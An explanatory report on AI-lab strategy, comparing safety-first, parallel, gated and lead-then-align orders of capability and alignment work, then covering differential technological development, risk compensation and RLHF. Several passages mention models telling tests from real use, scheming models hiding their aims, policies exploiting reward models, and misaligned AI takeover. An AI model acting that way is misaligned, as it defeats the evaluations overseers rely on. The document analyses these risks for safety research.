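# Should an AI laboratory combine capability and alignment work or do them in sequence?

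## The choice a laboratory faces

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Some of their work makes these models more capable and some makes them safer. Each company has to decide whether to do the safety work first, do both at once, or go ahead with capability work and stop it later. Every option involves a trade-off, because both kinds of work draw on the same resources. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that must divide its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, capability research and safety research.

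Capability means what an AI system can do, regardless of how it is used. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend and stay responsive to human oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and alignment as its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Safety includes alignment and other measures that prevent serious harm, such as monitoring, security and limits on use. Even a well-aligned model needs security, because it can become dangerous if thieves copy and retrain it. Keeping a badly aligned model in a closed, carefully monitored system may limit the harm it does.

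Entanglement is the degree to which the same research advances both capability and safety, or to which one depends on the other. When it is high, a laboratory can hardly finish one kind of work before starting the other. The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes from building a system safely, and researchers call it an alignment tax when alignment is the cause. A high tax gives a laboratory a reason to skimp on safety when a rival is close behind.

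### How a frontier model comes about

In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for outputs its developers want and penalises it for outputs they do not. The reward may come from people's stated preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

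During testing, developers measure what the model can do and how it behaves, and "red teams" search for inputs that cause harmful behavior. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

A company releases a model by letting outsiders download it or use it through a service the company runs. The company can also use the model internally, and it continues to monitor and update the model after release.

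The order in which a laboratory does capability and alignment work determines when someone may halt development. If they halt it just before release, a finished model is already on the laboratory's machines, where it could misbehave or be stolen. Halting before pretraining avoids both risks because there is no model yet.

### Four orders of work

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, describes the purpose of all these orders using two terms. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful systems it has developed or deployed so far, and its safety range is the most powerful systems it could develop or deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, capability restraint holds the frontier back, and risk evaluation shows the developer where the range ends. The four orders differ mainly in when the developer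 restrains capabilities.

**Safety-first sequencing** delays capability work until researchers have solved alignment, or a large part of it. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, favour a version that begins with a global pause and then enhances human intelligence so that more able people can solve alignment. The case for waiting is that a loss of control may be irreversible, while a short delay can free a surprising amount of compute for safety research. Gan describes a limited version called "learn-then-replay", in which a laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. If its compute doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late can hit every milestone exactly one year behind schedule with an eighth of its compute, instead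 of the half it would have needed on time. Much of the difference can go to safety. In Gan's scenario, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8. The magnitudes are judgements, not estimates, and Gan took them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The arithmetic also assumes that lessons from weak models will keep protecting people from strong ones. The opponents of waiting are most persuasive when they challenge this assumption. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology in bacteria. Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, took a related position on its research blog in 2025, arguing that alignment theory is not tractable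 in the short term, so developers must use applied methods and catch what goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that this largely means giving up confident, principled arguments for safety. By Gan's figures, if only half of early safety knowledge carries over to the strongest models, safety research must be at least 107 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, rather than 69 per cent, for learn-then-replay to work as promised. Amodei's objection, however, applies to the models of 2023. He calls today's models a gold mine of insight and now wants to slow down.

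In **parallel programmes**, separate teams pursue capability and safety at the same time, and neither waits for the other. The attraction is that safety researchers always have the newest model to study and, increasingly, to work with. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* argues that developers should direct the labour of frontier models towards safety in particular. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, describes a coming period when AI greatly speeds up both capability and safety research. A laboratory that had stopped at an earlier model would have less capable AI to help with its research.

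However, moving fast on both capability and alignment does not keep the frontier inside the range, and neither does anything else about doing them in parallel. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models, so they get less done before any given level of capability arrives. Competition also draws staff and compute towards capability work. In Gan's full-speed scenario, half of all compute goes to capability research, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety.

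**Gated development** lets capability work proceed to a set point, then pauses it until stated safety conditions hold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents of roughly this kind in 2025. Most of these documents are built from if-then commitments, in which the company takes certain measures if a model reaches a certain capability. The condition may be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Gates suit a developer who does not know how hard alignment will be, because capability work can resume quickly if alignment is easy and stays paused if it is hard. The developer also sets the terms before the temptation to continue is strongest.

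A gate depends on a reliable test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. A gate might also stay shut for a long time. Gan simulates a rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe reaches a ceiling. The rule delays development by a year if safety research is as productive as assumed, by 25 months if it is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need about a year to catch up with a halted leader, so in the two less productive cases the leader would have to break its rule or lose its lead.

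Under **lead-then-align**, the laboratory gets ahead of its rivals in capability, then pauses late in development and uses the lead to work on alignment before release. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises the most detailed version, a set of research notes. The notes assume a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months; Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the lead in a similar plan at two to nine months. In the notes, the company scales up until its models could automate both AI research and technical safety work. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy enough to take over managing further development. The later the pause, the more safety work the models can do in each month of it, and the closer the systems under study are to the ones that matter.

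The drawback is that the company accepts rising danger on the way to the pause and then has only months to use it. The roadmap concedes that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, and recommends the plan only as the best use of limited resources. It also predicts that real companies will scale past the stopping point. The advantage of pausing late is also uncertain. Gan compares starting dates for a twelve-month pause, devoted partly to safety research, within an 18-month run-up to AI that outperforms top experts. If early knowledge keeps its value, the best date is the first day, even if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way. If half of that knowledge is lost, the best date moves to the tenth month, and the pause then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, against 44.8 for starting at once. On these assumptions,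 a laboratory gains about three points by waiting, and it has to trust itself to stop. Much of the disagreement between safety-first sequencing and lead-then-align therefore depends on how well lessons from weaker models transfer to stronger ones.

### Three senses of "integrated"

Laboratories that reject a strict sequence often describe their capability and safety work as "integrated" or, in the words of the company Safe Superintelligence, "in tandem". These terms can mean that one team does both kinds of work, that both are part of one training process, or that one decision can stop both programmes.

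One team means the same researchers are responsible for both what a model can do and how it behaves. One training process means the run that raises capability also shapes behaviour, so there is no separate safety stage to shorten or skip. One decision means a single person or body has authority over both programmes and can halt them together if a safety finding warrants it.

A laboratory can have any of these without the others. A start-up of twenty people with no safety department is one team, but it may train for capability first and add safety training in a later run, and its investors may have fixed the launch date. A large company may have two separate teams that contribute to one training process. In the same run of reinforcement learning, one team may supply programming problems with checkable answers while the other supplies human judgements about which requests the model should refuse.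 A third company may keep both staff and training separate and still have a chief executive who can stop everything at short notice.

Only the power to stop directly affects whether capability outruns safety. Shared staff and training may improve the safety work, but a unified team that agrees its model is dangerous has achieved little if the model is still released. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that control of a model depends on careful training, the ability to look inside it, and whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Companies sometimes use that power. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported the disclosure of a training delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

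### Three readings of "safety ahead of capability"

The claim to keep safety ahead of capability is equally open to interpretation. At its narrowest, it means that a laboratory's safeguards are sufficient for the model it now has. This is Carlsmith's condition that the frontier lie inside the safety range. Requiring models to pass a safety check before release protects that condition.

On a more demanding reading, the safeguards will also be sufficient for the next model by the time it exists. A gate before training serves this purpose. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a research programme built around such a gate, in which copies of the current system, Agent N, work with human researchers to align its successor, Agent N+1. The programme ends with an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it is not hiding its own aims behind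 good behaviour. The programme depends on the initial agent not scheming and on each increase in capability being small.

On the remaining reading, the question is whether safety research is progressing faster than capability research. *R²AI* (2025) comes close to this reading when it argues that safety and capability should rise together, and it finds that safety has lagged far behind. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a way to measure the trend using an exponent for each risk. Scaling up helps if the exponent is below 1, alignment keeps pace if it is near 1, and "alignment debt" accumulates if it is above 1. The exponent describes current methods, so a better method can lower it.

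Suppose a laboratory could measure models and safeguards on a single scale. Its current model is at 40, and its safeguards are adequate for models up to 50. Every six months, capability research adds 20 points and safety research adds 5. The laboratory is safe today, but its next model will be at 60 when its safeguards reach only 55. If its safeguards had started at 80, they would be adequate for both the current model and the next, but their lead would shrink by 15 points every six months. After eighteen months, the model would be at 100 and the safeguards at 95. A competitor might have a model at 60, safeguards at 45, and safety research that gains 15 points in the time capability research gains 5. Its safeguards are catching up, but they are inadequate for both its current model and its next.

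Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Any measure will also make developers look better if they don't search hard for failures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* points out that developers spend no effort correcting failures they don't detect, and that these failures widen the gap between how aligned a model appears and how aligned it is.

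## Bostrom's principle of differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats that could destroy humanity or permanently cut off its future, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development". The principle is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. Bostrom argued that preventing a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, because there are many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild could destroy humanity. People can still influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, so that protection arrives before danger.

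In nanotechnology, the principle meant deploying defences before many independent powers had the means of attack. In biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom considered an advance neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it first.

In the same passage, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, early. He accepted that it had dangers of its own, but thought humanity would have to face them sooner or later. A superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up the development of defences against nanoweapons, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The principle's first application to AI therefore favoured speed. This argument is about whether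 to develop AI before other technologies, and it doesn't address what a laboratory should do first once it has decided to build AI.

### Why order matters if everything gets built

Restraint can look pointless if somebody will eventually build every feasible technology. Bostrom stated this premise precisely as the technological completion conjecture, which is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* traces the idea to a 2009 essay, *The Future of Humanity*.

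In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom concluded that the conjecture does not make it futile to cut funding for risky research. Even if a technology is certain to arrive, he argued, it matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context", and funders can change all three. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the passage.

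Suppose a new weapon and the defence against it will both exist by 2050, and each year with the weapon but no defence carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the weapon comes ten years before the defence, the chance of catastrophe in those years is about 18 per cent. If the defence comes first, the world avoids this risk and still ends up with both technologies.

Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. Speeding everything up equally would not have prevented those pandemics. The forum introduction quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The century would be more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years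 sooner.

Bostrom also noticed that scientists almost never call funding futile when a government offers more of it. A developer can have a selfish reason to believe that holding back is futile. If a technology brings its developer a small benefit and imposes a larger harm on everyone, a developer who thinks the harm is coming anyway may as well take the benefit. This reasoning fails if holding back would delay the technology long enough for a defence to appear.

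How much delay is possible depends on the technology. Sandberg reviews attempted bans on technologies ranging from margarine to blinding laser weapons and finds that none was fully effective. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, few people want it, and there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and have strong reasons to do so. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. A ban, like a lock, can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people, and public opposition plausibly stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. Frontier AI meets some of Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban but not others, since its data centres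 are highly visible but many people want what they produce.

### Telling protection from danger

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turn the principle into a tool for governments, funders and companies. They start with a specific risk, identify which technologies across a portfolio would raise or lower it, and ask which of those someone could speed up or delay. They draw on the example of climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies ahead of competing ones.

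"Differential Technology Development" names three kinds of technology worth advancing, and Sandberg, a co-author, explains them at more length. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the risky technology. Substitutes deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. In AI, alignment training would be a safety technology, stronger computer security would be a defensive one, and a narrow system that does one job well would be a substitute for a general agent.

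Differential technological development requires someone to foresee which technologies will protect people, and people have often been wrong about that. Sandberg recalls that when Hiram Maxim was asked whether the machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers then used it to build a stealth bomber.

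Nielsen argues that well-informed people disagree about which category a technology belongs in even when they know what it does, and that this is a deeper problem than bad forecasts. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or help companies and governments dominate people. Bostrom classed surveillance as risk-reducing in 2002, but many people would see it as a tool of tyranny. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders whether people apply that label based on what worries them at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. Even so, Nielsen finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protection will prove essential.

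Existing estimates do not settle whether speeding up AI would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Beckstead (2015), in *Differential Technological Development*, used the median answers from a 2008 conference survey, which put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, with 5 points of that from advanced AI. If safe AI would end the other dangers, each year sooner that it arrives removes about 0.16 points of other risk. But it also leaves one year less for safety research. If twenty more years of that research would halve the risk from AI, each lost year adds 0.125 points, and speeding up AI is slightly beneficial. If ten years would be enough, each lost year adds 0.25 points, and speeding up is harmful. The break-even point is about fifteen years, and nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of two.

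The objection is therefore strong against ranking whole technologies decades ahead, but weaker against predictions about the near future. Sandberg finds prediction easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement is incremental, and when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. AI improves fairly incrementally, but it is also a general-purpose technology, and Sandberg considers the effects of such technologies the hardest to predict. Nielsen proposes that independent and varied evaluators regularly re-evaluate each line of work. A laboratory can do this for its own projects far more easily than a government can for technologies decades away.

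Sandberg adds a reason to put more effort into speeding up protective technologies than into slowing down dangerous ones. A protective technology needs only one funder who judges it correctly, whereas stopping a dangerous one requires every capable developer to refrain. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will misjudge the risk and go ahead.

### Sorting the capabilities of AI

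*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, applies the principle within AI. It identifies the ability to do AI research and development as the most worrying capability, because once AI can do all of that work, progress may become so fast that systems that are easy to control are soon replaced by ones that are not. Forethought therefore proposes giving an international project a monopoly on training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim at dangerous abilities, such as automating machine-learning research, designing chips or engineering pathogens. Companies could build all other AI systems.

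At the same time, governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to speed up capabilities that help people cope with rapid change. Forethought's list includes forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiating agreements and fast teaching. Ideally, systems would be superhuman in these areas, as they already are at chess, before more general or more dangerous systems arrived. The rule on large training runs would be more acceptable to industry than a blanket ban and would give countries outside the project less reason to race. Forethought thinks it is enforceable because so few companies can afford runs of that size.

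Forethought concedes that outsiders might retrain a permitted model into a prohibited one. Deciding which models to prohibit may be even harder, because a model that can forecast well and reason through an unfamiliar policy problem has much of what a research assistant needs. Lead-then-align plans also depend on the prohibited capability for their safety work, so a company outside the international project could not follow both Forethought's advice and a lead-then-align plan.

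### A safety margin inside one laboratory

This report's own simple model, with made-up numbers, illustrates how the principle works inside a laboratory. Capability grows at speed *c*, in units per year, and safety grows at *a* + *bc*. The first term, *a*, is safety progress that needs no new capability, such as theory or experiments on existing models. The second term, *bc*, reflects entanglement, where *b* is the amount of safety progress that comes with each unit of capability progress, for instance because researchers have better models to study and work with.

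Each unit of capability requires *r* units of safety. The laboratory's safety margin is the safety it has minus the safety it needs, and each year it changes by

*a* + *bc* − *rc* = *a* + (*b* − *r*)*c*.

Let *a* = 1 and *r* = 1. The table gives the yearly change in the margin for two values of *b*.

| Speed of capability, *c* | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
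| 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

When *b* is 0.5, the fastest speed the laboratory can safely sustain is 2. At speed 1 the margin grows by half a unit a year, and at speed 3 it shrinks by half a unit a year. In general, the fastest safe speed is *a* / (*r* − *b*), as long as *r* is larger than *b*.

When *b* is 1.5, capability work produces more safety than it uses up. A laboratory that slows from speed 3 to speed 1 gains 1.5 units of margin a year instead of 2.5, so slowing down harms safety. People who defend fast development on safety grounds are in effect claiming that *b* exceeds *r*. The later evidence on learning from human feedback and on safety benchmarks bears on how large *b* is.

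Even then, the harm shows up only when laboratories are compared at the same date. Suppose two laboratories with *b* = 1.5 both start with no margin. After two years, the one at speed 3 has a margin of 5 and the one at speed 1 has a margin of 3. But the fast laboratory has already reached capability 6, while the slow one reaches that level after six years, with a margin of 9. As long as *a* is above zero, a slower laboratory always has the larger margin at a given level of capability. *Against racing to AGI* bases its case against speed on a comparison by level, since it considers how long researchers have to work with each generation of models. People who argue for speed usually compare by date, because they are worried about a rival or some other danger that would not be delayed if the laboratory slowed down.

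Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two kinds of danger, which helps to choose between the two comparisons. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use and accrues every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows and accrues with each gain in capability. If the only danger were a constant state hazard and safety knowledge grew at a steady rate, going slowly would only add months of exposure. In Gan's main scenario, however, danger rises steeply with capability, and three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability range, so reaching that half with more safety knowledge is worth the extra months.

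The model also gives a test for a single research project. A project that adds Δ*S* to safety and Δ*C* to capability changes the margin by Δ*S* − *r*Δ*C*, so it helps only if its safety gain is more than *r* times its capability gain. A technique that adds 3 units of safety and 2 of capability passes if *r* is 1 but fails if *r* is 2. Bostrom's "neutral" technologies are those for which Δ*S* = *r*Δ*C*.

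A laboratory applying the test should count only gains that would not have happened without its work. If a rival will publish the same capability trick next month, the laboratory's version adds very little to Δ*C*. But this is the futility argument on a smaller scale, and researchers who want to do the project have a motive to believe that such a rival exists.

### How the safety tax changes over time

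The margin model's least realistic assumption is that *r* is fixed. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the safety requirement vary with capability. Some problems are "once-and-done": error-correcting codes deal with noisy signals with little overhead, and fire-resistant materials work in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. Computer security is an ongoing problem, since every change in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Many problems are a mixture, requiring a large effort up front and a smaller ongoing one.

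Doing alignment work before capability work makes most sense if alignment is largely a problem that can be solved once. If it needs ongoing work, a laboratory cannot finish it before starting on capabilities.

If researchers measure both capability and safety by the money or labour invested in them, they can express the safety tax at each level of capability as the ratio of safety to capability. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, because a weak technology can do little harm, and to level off once nothing important is left to discover and developers pay only for upkeep. It should peak in between, when developers must also pay for the missing research. Whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax depends most on the height of the peak, then on how suddenly it comes and how long it lasts. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 per cent should be fairly easy to pay, but if safety ever needed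 a thousand times the investment that capability gets, developers would need very serious coordination.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, tentatively places the peak safety tax for AI in the period when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Before that, systems about as clever as people would struggle to build an independent power base or secretly run a leading AI laboratory. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of supervising smarter ones, though this depends on the middle period going well enough for them to do so.

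Unlike other dangerous technologies, AI can do research on itself, so the necessary tax also depends on which research laboratories automate first. The tax rises if they automate capability research before safety research, and falls if they do the reverse. In the margin model with *b* = 0.5, a laboratory at its safe limit does capability work at a speed of 2. If AI triples that speed to 6 and leaves *a* at 1, the margin starts to shrink by 2 units a year. If AI triples *a* first, the safe limit rises to 6.

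Cotton-Barratt sees reasons to expect the worse order, in which capability research is automated before safety research. Capability is easier to score, and a good score gives an automated researcher a target. Safety work may require a kind of philosophical judgement about which directions are safer, which could take longer to automate. Automation is also likely to be most uneven across fields in the middle period, so the gap between capability and safety research may be widest when the safety tax is highest. A laboratory could therefore apply Bostrom's principle by putting unusual effort into automating safety research early. Cotton-Barratt adds that AI that helps companies and governments reach agreements could make a high tax easier to bear, if it arrives before the peak. These approaches are limited in that some safety work may only become possible at a certain level of capability, and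 some may simply take time.

### When better safety invites more risk

In the margin model, speed is given, but laboratories choose their speed and may choose a higher one when safety improves. If a discovery raises *a* from 1 to 2, the fastest safe speed rises from 2 to 4. A laboratory that always runs at the limit then gains no margin and reaches each new level of capability in half the time.

Economists call this risk compensation. The standard example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* works out when a single laboratory would do the same. The laboratory picks a capability level *C* after others have done an amount *S* of safety work. Its expected payoff is the chance of survival, e^(−*C*/*S*), times *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better the laboratory considers life without AI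 than a catastrophe. The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*.

If *k* is zero, the laboratory raises *C* in step with *S*, and the chance of survival stays at 37 per cent regardless of the amount of safety work. In the more plausible case, where *k* is positive, more safety work can lower the chance of survival. With *k* = 1, the laboratory chooses to build nothing when safety work is 1, so survival is certain. When safety work rises to 2, the laboratory builds, and the chance of survival falls to 61 per cent. It falls further to 47 per cent when safety work reaches 4.

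These results assume that the laboratory's gains from more capability have no upper limit. Aeroplanes are a case where such gains are limited. Almost nobody would have flown in aeroplanes if they had kept crashing as often as the first prototypes. Making them safer led people to fly, which at first caused more crashes. Further safety work then made each flight much safer, because pilots gain so little by flying recklessly. The same could happen in AI, but only once extra capability stops being worth much.

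Competition usually makes the problem worse. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a contest in which each firm can improve performance by accepting more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* uses the model to explain a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align most systems and every company adopts it, but a few years later the deployed systems are as risky as ever. The breakthrough made each level of performance safer, so firms moved to higher performance to beat their rivals. This can cancel out the benefit of a small breakthrough. A large one still helps, because firms eventually hit a boundary past which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Small safety improvements therefore help most when firms are careless, since careless firms are already at the boundary.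 In one special case a breakthrough even raises total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine whether cheaper computing power leads to safer outcomes when firms can use it for safety or performance. Their summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that, for identical competitors, cheaper compute makes the outcome safer only if an equal increase in spending on both raises safety more than performance. If safety needs a growing share of compute as systems improve, expensive compute is the safer policy.

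Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers a more hopeful model, in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to full speed, while a safety threshold rises. If the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, a disaster could occur that would permanently end both firms' profits. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to hold back together, presumably because the threshold catches up sooner and they lose less by pausing. A higher risk of disaster above the threshold has the same effect. So work that only makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous encourages racing, while work that raises the threshold faster encourages patience. However, even firms that are willing to pause when slightly above the threshold will race once they are far above it.

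None of these models measures how real laboratories respond. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that learning from human feedback, by making models more reliable, may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable ones, but leaves open whether the effect in AI is large. When safety improves, the speed should therefore be fixed by some other means. In an illustrative scenario from Gan's simulation, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, while leaving them free to race, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on the share that goes to capability research lowers it to 4.1 per cent.

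### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, take the worry a step further and argue that safety measures may be dangerous in themselves. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but could not prevent the fall, so handing it over turns a few broken bones into a likely death. The philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

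1. A safety failure is certain to occur. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that nobody should make AI safer as a puzzle, leaving readers to decide what to reject. They also answer three groups of critics in advance. Optimists deny the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Mitigators accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, like someone putting a net under a climber. Holists object to judging everything by the first failure, because people may learn from it or the benefits of AI may outweigh it.

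The philosophers argue against all three that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also requires extremely fine control, while causing harm does not. Even if safety and danger stay balanced on average, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad moment is enough to cause harm.

Whether failure is certain in the long run depends on whether the yearly risk has a floor. If the risk stays at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent after a century and approaches certainty after that. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance of any failure ever is about 19 per cent. The argument about fallible people makes a floor plausible for any one system under human control, but it does not show that society must keep building more powerful systems while the floor remains.

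The focus on the first failure is a bigger weakness. A climber with broken bones goes home, but a laboratory whose system fails at low power may carry on. In that case, withholding safety measures adds smaller, earlier failures without preventing the later and worse ones. The conclusion follows only if the early failure is bad enough to stop the climb and mild enough to survive. Cappelen and colleagues reply to those who hope to learn from failure that the same reasoning applies to each new climb. But they admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a mild first failure would change nothing and a severe one would end climbing for good.

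The argument is strongest against safety measures that let developers build systems they would otherwise have been afraid to build. It has no force against measures that stop developers from building more capable systems. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. A gate that keeps a laboratory from training its next model reduces the harm a failure could cause, whereas a better alignment technique with no gate may increase it.

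## Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Alignment researchers developed it partly to address safety concerns, and companies adopted it because it made their models more useful. It is the best-known case of one line of research advancing both alignment and products, so it is a good test of how far a laboratory can separate the two.

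### How the method works

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores whatever the system does. A video game supplies one, but nobody knows how to write one for tidying a table. If designers use a rough approximation, the system may learn to raise its score in ways they never wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind linked this difficulty to concerns about misaligned AI. They had the system learn the reward function from people instead.

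First, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. Comparing clips is easier than giving them consistent numerical scores, and people can do it for tasks they could not perform themselves.

A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a total score *R*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

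e^(*R*_A) / (e^(*R*_A) + e^(*R*_B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. With a three-point gap, the figure is 95 per cent. Chess ratings turn differences in points into chances of winning in much the same way.

Finally, the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, learns through practice to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model can rate far more behaviour than a person could watch, so the policy can learn a lot from a few human judgements. All three processes run at once, with people comparing new clips as the policy changes.

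In eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched systems that learned from the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The system improved substantially on most but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

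Christiano and colleagues tested giving the system all its feedback at the start of training, and found that the reward model captured only part of what the task required. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. The researchers concluded that people have to give feedback throughout training. With this method, at least, a laboratory therefore cannot finish the alignment work before the system starts to become capable.

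### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned to predict text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used RLHF to train it for the second task. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. The reward model learned from contractors' rankings of four to nine outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts (ranking nine outputs yields 36 comparisons). OpenAI then trained the language model on 31,000 prompts to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version made it harder for the language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

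The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

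The large GPT-3 still did better than the small InstructGPT on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. GPT-3 scored 78 per cent and InstructGPT scored 55. RLHF made the small model much better at using the abilities it had to do what people asked, without making it more capable than the large one.

Training on human feedback improved some aspects of alignment more than others. In tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41). It was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more toxic when asked to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in training, and described the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. The commercial gain came mainly from following instructions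 better, which is the part of alignment that customers notice most.

The training also made the model worse on some standard tests. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when their prompts included worked examples.

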